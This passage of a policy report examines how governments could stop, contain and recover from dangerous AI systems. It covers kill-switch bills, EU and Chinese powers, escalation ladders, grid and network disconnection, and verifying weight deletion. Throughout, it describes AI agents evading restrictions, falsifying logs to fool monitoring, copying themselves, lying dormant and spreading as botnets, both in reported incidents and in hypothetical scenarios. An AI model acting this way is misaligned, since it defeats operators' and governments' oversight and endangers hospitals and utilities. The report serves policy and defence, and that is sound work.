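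The plan also addresses the technical side of a shutdown more thoroughly than the federal bills do. Developers would have to work out with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the plan acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable.

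For now these are recommendations, and California has no such power. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

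Federal law could still limit California's plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are large parts of the plan. The bill does not list emergency shutdown among those duties, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose much of the information it would need to use that power well. Trahan's revised version would override only weaker state laws.

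| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's plan | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials | European Commission |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control | The Commission finds the measure necessary and appropriate |
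| Models used only internally | Doubtful | Covered | Covered, including in training | Doubtful |
| Duration of an order | No limit stated | Up to 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | Until the imminent danger has passed | No limit stated |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | In committee, under revision | No bill yet | In force |

### European and Chinese powers

The European Union already has the kind of statutory power that Americans are debating. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined as much as one that withholds information.

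The procedure suits a risk that develops over weeks better than an attack already under way. The Commission can demand risk reduction only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole Union. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Developers normally have at least ten working days to give their side before a decision, although the Commission can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases. Article 93 does not specify who would take an urgent decision at a weekend, or how quickly.

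The words "restrict", "withdraw" and "recall" also come from product law, where they apply to products a company has put on the market. This power, like the Commission's power to evaluate models, may therefore not cover a model used only internally. An order might also have limited effect outside Europe, because the developer could comply by blocking European users.

By early December 2026, no use of Article 93 against a frontier model had become public. However, in March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator used a different law to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, so the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The regulator was worried about privacy and children, and did not have to show that the model was dangerous.

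Chinese authorities have broader powers over online services and use them more readily. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order the provider to fix a violation, and if the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The Cybersecurity Law adds general powers to suspend a business or close a website. In 2024, for example, a local regulator in Chongqing suspended an AI writing website's text generator for 15 days because it had produced banned content.

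Those rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The same gap weakens the European law and the Kill Switch Act. In China, more general laws on cybersecurity and emergencies could partly fill it.

China has also started to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, names AI security among the risks to prepare for, and the national cybersecurity standards committee has issued guidance on emergency response for generative AI services. Such plans help settle which bodies coordinate the response and how they classify an incident, but do not show whether officials could get a developer to stop a misbehaving agent within an hour.

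There is no public record of a Chinese order to shut down a frontier model because it was dangerous or out of control. This is only weak evidence that no such order has been given, because officials can instruct a company privately and the company has little reason to publicise it.

### Who in Washington would decide?

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the decision and signed the letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department had a tool that worked immediately, whatever its legal merits. It also has CAISI's testers, but the published letter does not mention any test.

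The Department of Homeland Security's current powers are poorly suited to restricting or shutting down a model. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, can issue emergency directives that bind civilian federal agencies, so it could make them stop using a model, but it cannot order the developer to switch the model off for anyone else. The intelligence agencies have relevant knowledge but little authority over American companies. Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the National Security Agency sole authority to decide, using classified criteria, which models count as covered frontier models, but it forbids officials to turn the resulting review into a licensing requirement.

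In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". A president can use such a body to coordinate agencies and settle disputes between them, which would be valuable in an emergency. But creating the force does not give it power over private companies. To get a model shut down, it would still need Commerce to send a letter, another agency to find a statute that applies, or the developer to agree.

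The two main bills would put different departments in charge of the decision. The Kill Switch Act would give it to Homeland Security, with Commerce and intelligence officials as advisers. The FRONTIER Act would give it to Commerce, and would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that an order from Homeland Security came from the wrong department. Officials could perhaps also avoid the FRONTIER Act's safeguards by citing foreign espionage, as Lutnick's letter did.

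Commerce and CISA are both reasonable choices to decide whether a model is dangerous, but on balance Commerce seems better, provided it has to ask CISA which services depend on the model. Commerce would know more about the model because, under the FRONTIER Act, it would receive the incident reports and license the auditors. CISA knows the operators of power grids, hospitals and banks, so it is better placed to predict what a shutdown would break.

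Congress could pass either bill and the government could still be too slow. Neither bill names a duty officer who may act when the secretary is unreachable, or requires the departments to rehearse an order with the developers that would receive it. In June, the department only had to deliver a letter to Anthropic, which answered the same evening. A developer that disputes the facts, or whose staff have lost control of the system, would be a harder test of the government's order.

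## Can a government stop a system that its developer cannot or will not stop?

An order to stop a model fails if the company refuses to obey it or can no longer do so. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what American authorities could do in that case, and in particular whether they could cut the electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough.

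The paper describes four ways control through the developer can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act, because the system is operating on its own. The system may be using the company's passwords and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

Disagreement is probably the most likely of the four for now. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue, and two weeks later its agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for failures it did not cause. In November, after failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated on television an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence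 could be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations instead pointed to technical causes such as a router installation and a software bug. Mullin added that he was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks, but under the AI Kill Switch Act he would decide whether a system has escaped control.

The four failures are not independent, because a capable system could cause several at once by deceiving the people who watch it. Colgan and colleagues expect a hostile system to try this. If the failures were independent and each had a one in ten chance, all four would coincide in one incident out of 10,000. Because they aren't, a government can't assume that at least one of the developer's safeguards will hold.

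### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses so that the least precise and most costly come last. At every step, a government has only partial authority over the people who would have to act.

| Step | Who acts | Government's authority over them | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company that deploys the model | Reporting duties; no general right to watch live activity | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
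| 2. Voluntary disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Mostly persuasion | The agent holds passwords or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | In the EU, requests backed by fines; in the US, export-control letters of doubtful legality | Copies already run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | Court orders | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court takes time |
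| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, data centre operator | Emergency powers that do not fit the case well | Responders have to reach many companies, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6. Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator | No clear power to order it urgently | Backup power keeps the computers on, or the agent uses computers abroad |

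An agent may already have started work that continues after its credentials are cancelled. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives the example of a broadband company's support agent that can change network settings and notify contractors. He suggests that companies run a drill with harmless simulated tasks. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through, then checks independently whether the queued changes stopped and whether any tasks the agent had delegated to other programs ended.

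Regulators could require the same drill wherever agents control important services. California's expert panel has similarly recommended that developers have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to CalMatters. But such a test would cover only the copies that the developer runs. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same limit because, as DW explains, it relies on the affected company to disable its own system rather than on a physical switch.

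Disconnecting a data centre from the internet has two advantages over cutting its power. It stops the agent from reaching anyone outside even if the building has its own generators, and it preserves the computers' memory for investigators. Technicians can unplug a single customer if the operator helps, but otherwise responders have to find every carrier with a cable into the building and persuade or compel each one to disconnect it.

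### An agent on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately capable system running on hardware that responders can identify. They do not base their case on a threat to civilisation, because officials facing one might ignore the legal obstacles.

In their example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a colocation data centre, which many customers share. The licence restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's legitimate billing account. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

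The developer can't shut down the agent, and nobody has a full list of its credentials, which rules out the second and third steps. Suppose that a hospital then notices something, and everyone involved works quickly. The response might go like this:

| Time | What happens | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A hospital finds a strange login and a payment to a consultancy that nobody hired | It looks like ordinary fraud |
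| Monday, 18:00 | Its security contractor traces the login to the shared data centre | The trace identifies the building but not the customer |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The FBI connects three similar cases and obtains the customer's name | Each victim reported separately |
| Tuesday, 20:00 | The firm checks its logs and denies that its agent is involved | The logs are false |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | The developer confirms that it cannot reach the firm's copy | Someone had to work out which model the agent uses |
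| Wednesday, 16:00 | Government lawyers ask a judge for an order | They needed sworn evidence |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | The judge signs it | The request is unusual |
| Thursday, 02:00 | Data centre staff switch off the right machines | They had to match the order to particular equipment |

The machines stop after 65 hours. The judge takes four of those hours, but 55 pass before anyone goes to court. A quick way to find out who runs a powerful model in a given building would therefore save more time than a duty judge. Investigators could also save hours by checking the firm's denial against the data centre's traffic records, which the agent is less likely to have altered. But even an instant response on Monday morning would have come weeks after the first break-in.

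Courts have approved comparable operations. In 2011, Microsoft obtained a court order and, with the help of US marshals, disconnected control servers for the Rustock spam network at hosting companies in several American cities. But Microsoft had investigated for months first, and human criminals ran the network.

Here, the government would have to explain whom it is suing. Federal law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a person from committing fraud, and the false consulting fees look like fraud. But the firm doesn't know about them, and the agent is not a legal person. A judge might well grant the order anyway, especially with hospitals at risk, but the government's lawyers would be making a new argument during an emergency.

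### Would cutting the power work?

A data centre that loses its grid supply usually keeps running. Batteries take over at once and last for minutes while diesel generators start. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two and have contracts for more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Many data centres can also switch to their own power supplies at once. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 of them to do so within moments, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Grid operators had to reduce generation to keep the system stable. Abruptly disconnecting a very large data centre could therefore disrupt other customers' electricity while the agent inside kept running.

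If a utility cut a data center's power at noon on Monday, an agent there might still be running on backup generators on Wednesday. Police could go in and stop the generators, but if they can get in with someone who knows the equipment, they can switch off the right servers instead. Cutting the grid supply is mainly useful when the generators fail, or when police can block fuel deliveries but can't enter the building.

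Cutting power to a shared building would also hurt its other customers. A server with eight AI chips uses roughly 10 kilowatts. If the system runs on one such server and the building uses 30 megawatts, a complete power cut would shut down 3,000 times as much equipment as necessary, perhaps including a hospital's records or an emergency call centre. That is a good reason to prefer switching off a single rack, even if it takes longer to find the right one.

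Some utilities have a legal right to cut off data centres under a "kill switch" law, described by pv magazine, that lets them forcibly disconnect large, non-critical users during grid emergencies. But such laws also give operators a reason to generate their own electricity. An executive at Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power systems, told the magazine's sister publication that the risk of sudden shutoffs was "simply unsustainable" for operators that have promised their customers constant service. He has a commercial interest in this view, but if operators share it, disconnection from the grid will become even less effective.

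### Emergency powers over electricity and communications

Congress designed the main federal emergency authority over electricity to keep power flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Department of Energy to order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity during a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the department's unprecedented use of the section in 2025 to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was about to close. The order led to litigation over it and its costs, so a government that stretched the section further could expect a legal fight.

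The department has used the same power on data centres. In January 2026, during a severe cold spell, it authorised PJM, the largest US grid operator, to tell data centres and factories to switch on their backup generators (Bloomberg, *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households*, 2026). A second order in May allowed PJM to do this as a last resort when blackouts threaten (Gibson Dunn, *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*). As of July, grid operators had not needed the authority during that summer's heat waves (Spotlight PA, 2026). These orders take data centres off the grid but are meant to keep the computers running, so they would not stop an agent.

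Another section of the Act is a better fit when an electronic attack threatens the grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures to protect the grid. The agent on rented servers had broken into utilities, so the government could argue that disconnecting it protects the power supply. If the agent had attacked only hospitals, that argument would be much weaker.

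Communications law has a similar gap. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The president's power over radio also covers other national emergencies, but data centres connect to the internet mostly through cables. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal authorities for forced network disconnection ill-suited, untested or both. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for an emergency in which something happening inside one facility endangers people thousands of miles away.

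Governments could address part of this problem when they approve a data centre's power supply. AI Now Institute's *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies* recommends that cities reserve the right to reduce or temporarily shut off a data centre's power to protect residents' supply. A similar clause could apply to dangerous activity on the data centre's computers, in which case it should also cover the backup generators and network cables.

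The federal government could also bring data centres under its grid reliability rules. The campaign group Public Citizen has asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to clarify that the national reliability body can require data centres to register. Registration would give officials a list of large sites and someone to call, but it would not reveal which models run there.

### Automatic breakers and graded escalation

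Some incidents could be over before a judge has read the court filings. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can quickly reset. US stock exchanges use one that stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Nuclear reactors and power grids also have them.

He considers breakers suitable mainly for accidental loss of control, for instance when many automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene, because separating the systems ends the trouble. An adversarial system, which works against its operators, would adapt to such a measure. In that case he recommends that responders start with targeted isolation and escalate to harsher measures, each of which needs approval from a higher level. They should not relax any measure until they have verified that the threat is gone.

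Both approaches have three classes, according to how much critical infrastructure the response has to disrupt.

| Class | Scale of the response | Breakers for accidental incidents | Escalation against an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolation, mandatory human approval | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response |
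| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The breach of Hugging Face would be in Class 0, since OpenAI could stop the agents itself once it understood what was happening. It is harder to say whether the breach was accidental or adversarial. Gruetzemacher gives unplanned coordination among many agents as an example of an accident, which fits the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's systems. But these agents also evaded restrictions and falsified records.

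OpenAI's first response in July was close to a quick reset, and agents escaped again the day after OpenAI resumed testing. If the company had treated the agents as adversaries, it would have kept the tests suspended until it understood how they were communicating.

Responders will often have to act before they know which kind of incident they face. A sensible default would be a breaker that stops the system automatically but lets only a person restart it. The Future of Life Institute has proposed this for all advanced AI systems. For the most capable ones, it wants a dead man's switch, which stops a system unless someone keeps confirming that it may continue.

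Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a system disconnects if anything disables its breaker. This is clearly right for an experimental research system but riskier for a service that a hospital depends on, because an attacker could shut down the service just by damaging the breaker. These services need a fallback that works without AI before anyone installs such a breaker.

Companies have started to build these systems. OpenAI's goal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI system that monitors the agents' reasoning. A government could make such breakers compulsory, approve the conditions that trip them and test the breakers without warning. It would then be using its authority before an incident, when there is time for argument. But regulators would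 have to set the first thresholds with little evidence, since Somani and colleagues found that there are no agreed ones.

Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce breakers now with little political difficulty. That is plausible for Class 0, where a false alarm interrupts one company's work. But he considers breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off power, food and medical supplies for a huge number of people.

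### Last-resort global measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, covers three measures a government could try if a dangerous system had already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that attack the rogue system. In principle, a country could carry out each of these quickly and alone.

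The pulse would come from a nuclear explosion high above the earth, which can damage electronics across a vast area. Its effects are hard to predict. In 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Modern electronics are more delicate, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that some data centres have shielding. A pulse could therefore destroy equipment that hospitals and waterworks depend on and still miss some of the target computers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

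Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but tens of thousands of separate networks would have to stop carrying traffic. Gruetzemacher notes Vermeer's finding that a complete shutdown would be particularly difficult. A partial shutdown might slow the system down but would probably leave copies running. It would also interrupt payments, deliveries and much of the communication that responders need.

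Vermeer suggests two kinds of AI tool. One would find and delete copies of the rogue system, while the other would spread rapidly and compete with it for computing resources. Gruetzemacher objects that the first kind would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target to be effective. A government that released such a tool might then have to stop it as well as the original system.

None of these is a usable plan today, but they might become relevant if a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proves right. IBTimes UK reports that in September 2026 he said a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Court orders against data centres would do little to stop such a botnet, because many of the computers would be in people's homes and offices.

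### Copies, open weights and unregistered hardware

All six steps on the ladder depend on finding the computers. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. A court order that takes 65 hours comes far too late if a system can copy itself and find somewhere else to run. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

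It is less clear how many systems can do this. Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was more doubtful about models copying themselves. The two sources may be describing different things. The program that directs an agent is small and can run almost anywhere, but it often relies on a model on the developer's servers, in which case the developer can still cut it off. An agent with its own copy of the weights is much harder to stop.

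Anyone can download an open-weight model and run their own copy. A government can order a website to remove the file, which may slow further downloads, but it can only look for the computers running existing copies and deal with each one separately. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify these models with little oversight, so the version causing the incident may be one that nobody has tested.

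Unregistered hardware makes the search harder. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply records that governments would use to find them. Some chips are also in military facilities, whose owners may not want to declare them. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data centre will rarely involve just two or three, because a system that has spread at all has probably spread widely. In that case, a list of the ten largest sites would be of limited use.

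### Can governments lose the ability to restrain AI for good?

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long. He is mainly concerned with stopping the development of dangerous models, but many of the same conditions determine whether a government can stop a model that is already running.

Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. He argues that training a model takes more hardware than running it, and that governments can find and monitor sites with the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that training a frontier model may take. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a government would have to monitor far more and far smaller sites, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

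He lists 15 ways they could lose this ability and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He rates four as reversible, including political influence by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can survive without human help.

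How long governments have depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and nothing else changes, an equally capable one could be trained on eight chips in about eight and a half years at the slow rate, or a little over two years at the fast one. That range is too wide for anyone to predict the timing with much confidence.

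Deletion is hard to verify, which matters a great deal when rival countries have to trust each other, but in an emergency a government can accomplish a lot without finding every copy of a model. Eight chips can run only a limited number of agents at once, whereas the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700. If officials can shut down the large clusters, the remaining copies may do much less harm. Barnett partly accepts this, writing that models that need a lot of computing power to be dangerous may be confined to large, monitored sites. Control could therefore weaken gradually over years. His argument is strongest for a model that can do catastrophic damage from a single small cluster.

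Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is also very broad. It includes any system that could substantially help to develop a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. He assumes that no existing system meets this definition, but a critic could argue that some already do, since developers use them in AI research. The window he wants to keep open would then already have closed by his own standard, and governments would need a plan for models that exist.

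Untracked chips may matter less over time, because they wear out and newer chips outperform them. If governments tracked all new production, untracked chips would make up a smaller share of the total each year. But better algorithms allow old chips to do more.

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution at any time, so it holds only if the precautions impose little burden. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar case for what it calls "radical optionality", but limits it to policies that increase safety without significantly hindering innovation.

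Several of Barnett's proposals seem to pass that test, including mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and research on monitoring chips. His suggestion that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips is harder to justify, because universities and small companies would have to rent computing power from a few large cloud providers, some of which develop frontier models themselves. A register of large purchases would burden them much less, and it could have helped investigators find the right machines sooner in the case of the agent on rented servers.

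## How would a government know that the danger is over, and who restores what was shut down?

Suppose data centre staff have just switched off the rented servers running the agent, 65 hours after a hospital noticed a strange login. The agent can no longer act through those machines, but it has already broken into a few hundred organisations, and the credentials it created there may still work. If it also left a program on one of their networks that can start a new copy elsewhere, the incident will resume when somebody reconnects that network.

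Gruetzemacher wants responders to finish removing the threat, a step he calls threat neutralisation, before they relax any restriction. If they lift containment too early, the danger returns at nearly its original size, and a system that works against its operators may have learned from its first failure. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in July 2026, when agents escaped again a day after it resumed testing.

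Responders to a human intrusion have mostly finished once they have shut the intruder out and fixed the flaw he used. But OpenAI blamed the July breach partly on its model's behavior. A fresh copy of the model might well have done the same thing in a similar test, so OpenAI had to deal with the model as well as the holes in its network.

### Finding every foothold

Axios reported that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. To remove the agents, Hugging Face closed the flaws they had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, checked that its published software packages were clean, and advised users to replace their own access tokens.

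Rebuilding a machine is slower than cleaning it but safer. To clean it, responders have to find every change the intruder made, whereas a rebuilt machine contains only what its operator put back.

Hugging Face could do this only on its own systems, so the other services that the agents had used had to search theirs. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) describes the credentials that the agents used on those services as publicly exposed.

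Complete removal becomes less likely as the number of victims grows. If 300 organisations each have a 99% chance of finding everything, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. On average, three organisations would still be compromised, and nobody would know which ones.

Waiting without seeing any activity can make responders more confident that no active copy survives, but it doesn't help them rule out a dormant one. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that an active copy survives, and their monitoring has an 80% chance of detecting such a copy within a week. If they detect nothing that week, the chance falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2%. For a dormant copy of the kind Gruetzemacher describes, a 10% chance would stay at 10%, because there would be no activity to detect. Such a system would have to split its weights across many household devices and leave behind a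 small program that follows the news to choose when to restart. It would run very slowly, and there is no public evidence that one has ever existed.

Accidental incidents are easier to end because disabling the channel through which the agents coordinated may be enough. For an adversarial system, the only near-certain method Gruetzemacher offers is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the networks and computers. He doubts that anyone would do so unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

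A government will therefore have to declare the danger over while some doubt remains. It could reasonably do so once responders have closed every foothold they know of, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, and shown that they can quickly detect and stop a restart. The last of these matters most because it limits the damage if they have missed something.

### Can a developer prove that it has deleted a model?

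Missing a copy of the weights is worse than missing a credential that gives an agent access to one system, because the copy is the whole model. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, and weights of that size would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Developers also routinely make many copies. During training, they run instances of the model on many chips and regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. A company that saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would make 2,160, and an inspector would have to ask what happened to each.

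The easiest evidence to provide is a sworn statement that no copies remain. The executive who signs it can be prosecuted for lying, but may not know about a copy that an engineer or a thief has made.

Storage records are better because they can show which computers held the weights and when someone deleted them. Inspectors can compare these records with backups and the records of any cloud company that hosted the model. However, Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs might not reveal a side-channel attack, in which someone works out the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware.

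An inspector could also watch the developer destroy the drives, or ask for a proof of secure erasure. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes this proof as a protocol that convinces a distant verifier that a device has erased all its memory. In the simplest version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that has stored it all has no room for anything else.

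The device can falsely appear to have erased its memory if an accomplice elsewhere stores the data for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) presents three protocols that deter this, but they are designed for small devices with few resources, not for data centres. Even a perfect proof gives strong assurance only about the machines tested, not about a separate drive that might hold a copy.

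Better chips might help investigators find unknown copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips could sign certificates of the work they have done, including which model produced a given output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally record a signed fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. Investigators could then trace a model across all the chips a developer had declared, but they would miss a copy on an undeclared cluster.

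Some cryptographic proofs can show which version of a model is in use. With the method in *ZK-APEX* (2025), a company could prove that its answers come from a certified version of a model that has "unlearned" certain data. This could reassure customers that they are not using the old version, but the method explicitly does not cover physical deletion of the old weights.

Accounting for every copy would be easier if the developer had made only a few. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores a model and runs it entirely inside the device. If the only copies were in such modules, destroying the modules would come close to proving deletion. The device is still a proposal, though, and the developer would also have to account for the copies it made in training. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*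 (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) present ways to detect weights that are being sent out of a server hidden in a model's ordinary answers. Barnett's warning applies here too, because a copy may have left before the monitoring began.

He concludes that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. A government cannot get proof of deletion, but it can still get useful assurance by combining records, inspections and staff interviews, particularly if the developer cooperates and there is no sign of theft.

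Deleting the model immediately may also be a mistake, because investigators need it to find out what went wrong. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its main model after the July breach. A government could ask a company to do the same and to split the key with a public body, so that neither could run the model alone. Destroying the key after the investigation would make that copy permanently unreadable.

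### The Irish health service in 2021

No known AI incident has interrupted essential services on a large scale, but a ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health system, gives some idea of how long restoration can take. On 14 May 2021, criminals who had been in its network for eight weeks encrypted many of its computers. The service switched off all its IT systems that day to stop the attack from spreading. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments.

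The criminals released the decryption key six days later. Decrypting all the servers and restoring 99% of the applications still took until 21 September, 130 days after the attack, according to an independent review that the consultancy PwC published that December. The service's own IT staff did much of the work, with help from contractors and the Irish military. PwC found that they had no ready list of the most important clinical systems, so they could not concentrate on those first. PwC also thought recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

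### Who decides what comes back?

A list like the one Ireland lacked has to rank services by how soon people come to harm without them and by what else depends on them. An emergency call centre comes before payroll, but a hospital's laboratory system may have to wait until its staff's login system is working. Responders can also restore part of the infrastructure first. Gruetzemacher suggests they might turn the power back on while keeping networks disconnected, which would give people heating and refrigeration without letting a surviving copy of the AI communicate.

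Until a service returns, its users need a substitute, such as an older model or manual work. The operator then has to check the restored system's data as well as its software. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until responders have verified removal, and suggests that AI data centres might need a purpose-built one. If an agent has been altering records for six weeks, last night's backup contains the alterations, and the operator may have to choose between reliable old data and unreliable recent data.

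The riskiest decision is when to let the model run again, and its developer usually makes it. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include confirming containment before agents resume work. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should also carry out a structured risk assessment and resume only when their leadership is satisfied.

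That is sensible advice, but it leaves the judgement to people who lose money every day the model is off. OpenAI's managers were presumably satisfied when the company resumed testing on 7 July. A government tester could recreate the conditions of the incident and see whether the model behaves differently. The developer could then bring the model back in stages, at first without internet access and for only a few users.

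| Decision | Who makes it today | What a government could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which services return first | Each operator, for its own services | A ranking across sectors, agreed in advance |
| What to use in the meantime | The customer | Priority access to other models; a duty to rehearse manual work |
| Whether a restored system is clean | The operator and its contractors | Extra specialists; signs of intrusion that other victims have found |
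| Whether the model may run again | The developer, unless a government order is in force | An independent test and published conditions for release |

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026 shows what customers face when a model is withdrawn without warning. It was a fairly mild case, as Fable had been available for only three days, according to the Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee). New sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable ended with an error, and software that called Fable by name stopped getting answers. Chat users could therefore carry on almost at once, but a company's automated process might fail until an engineer changed it.

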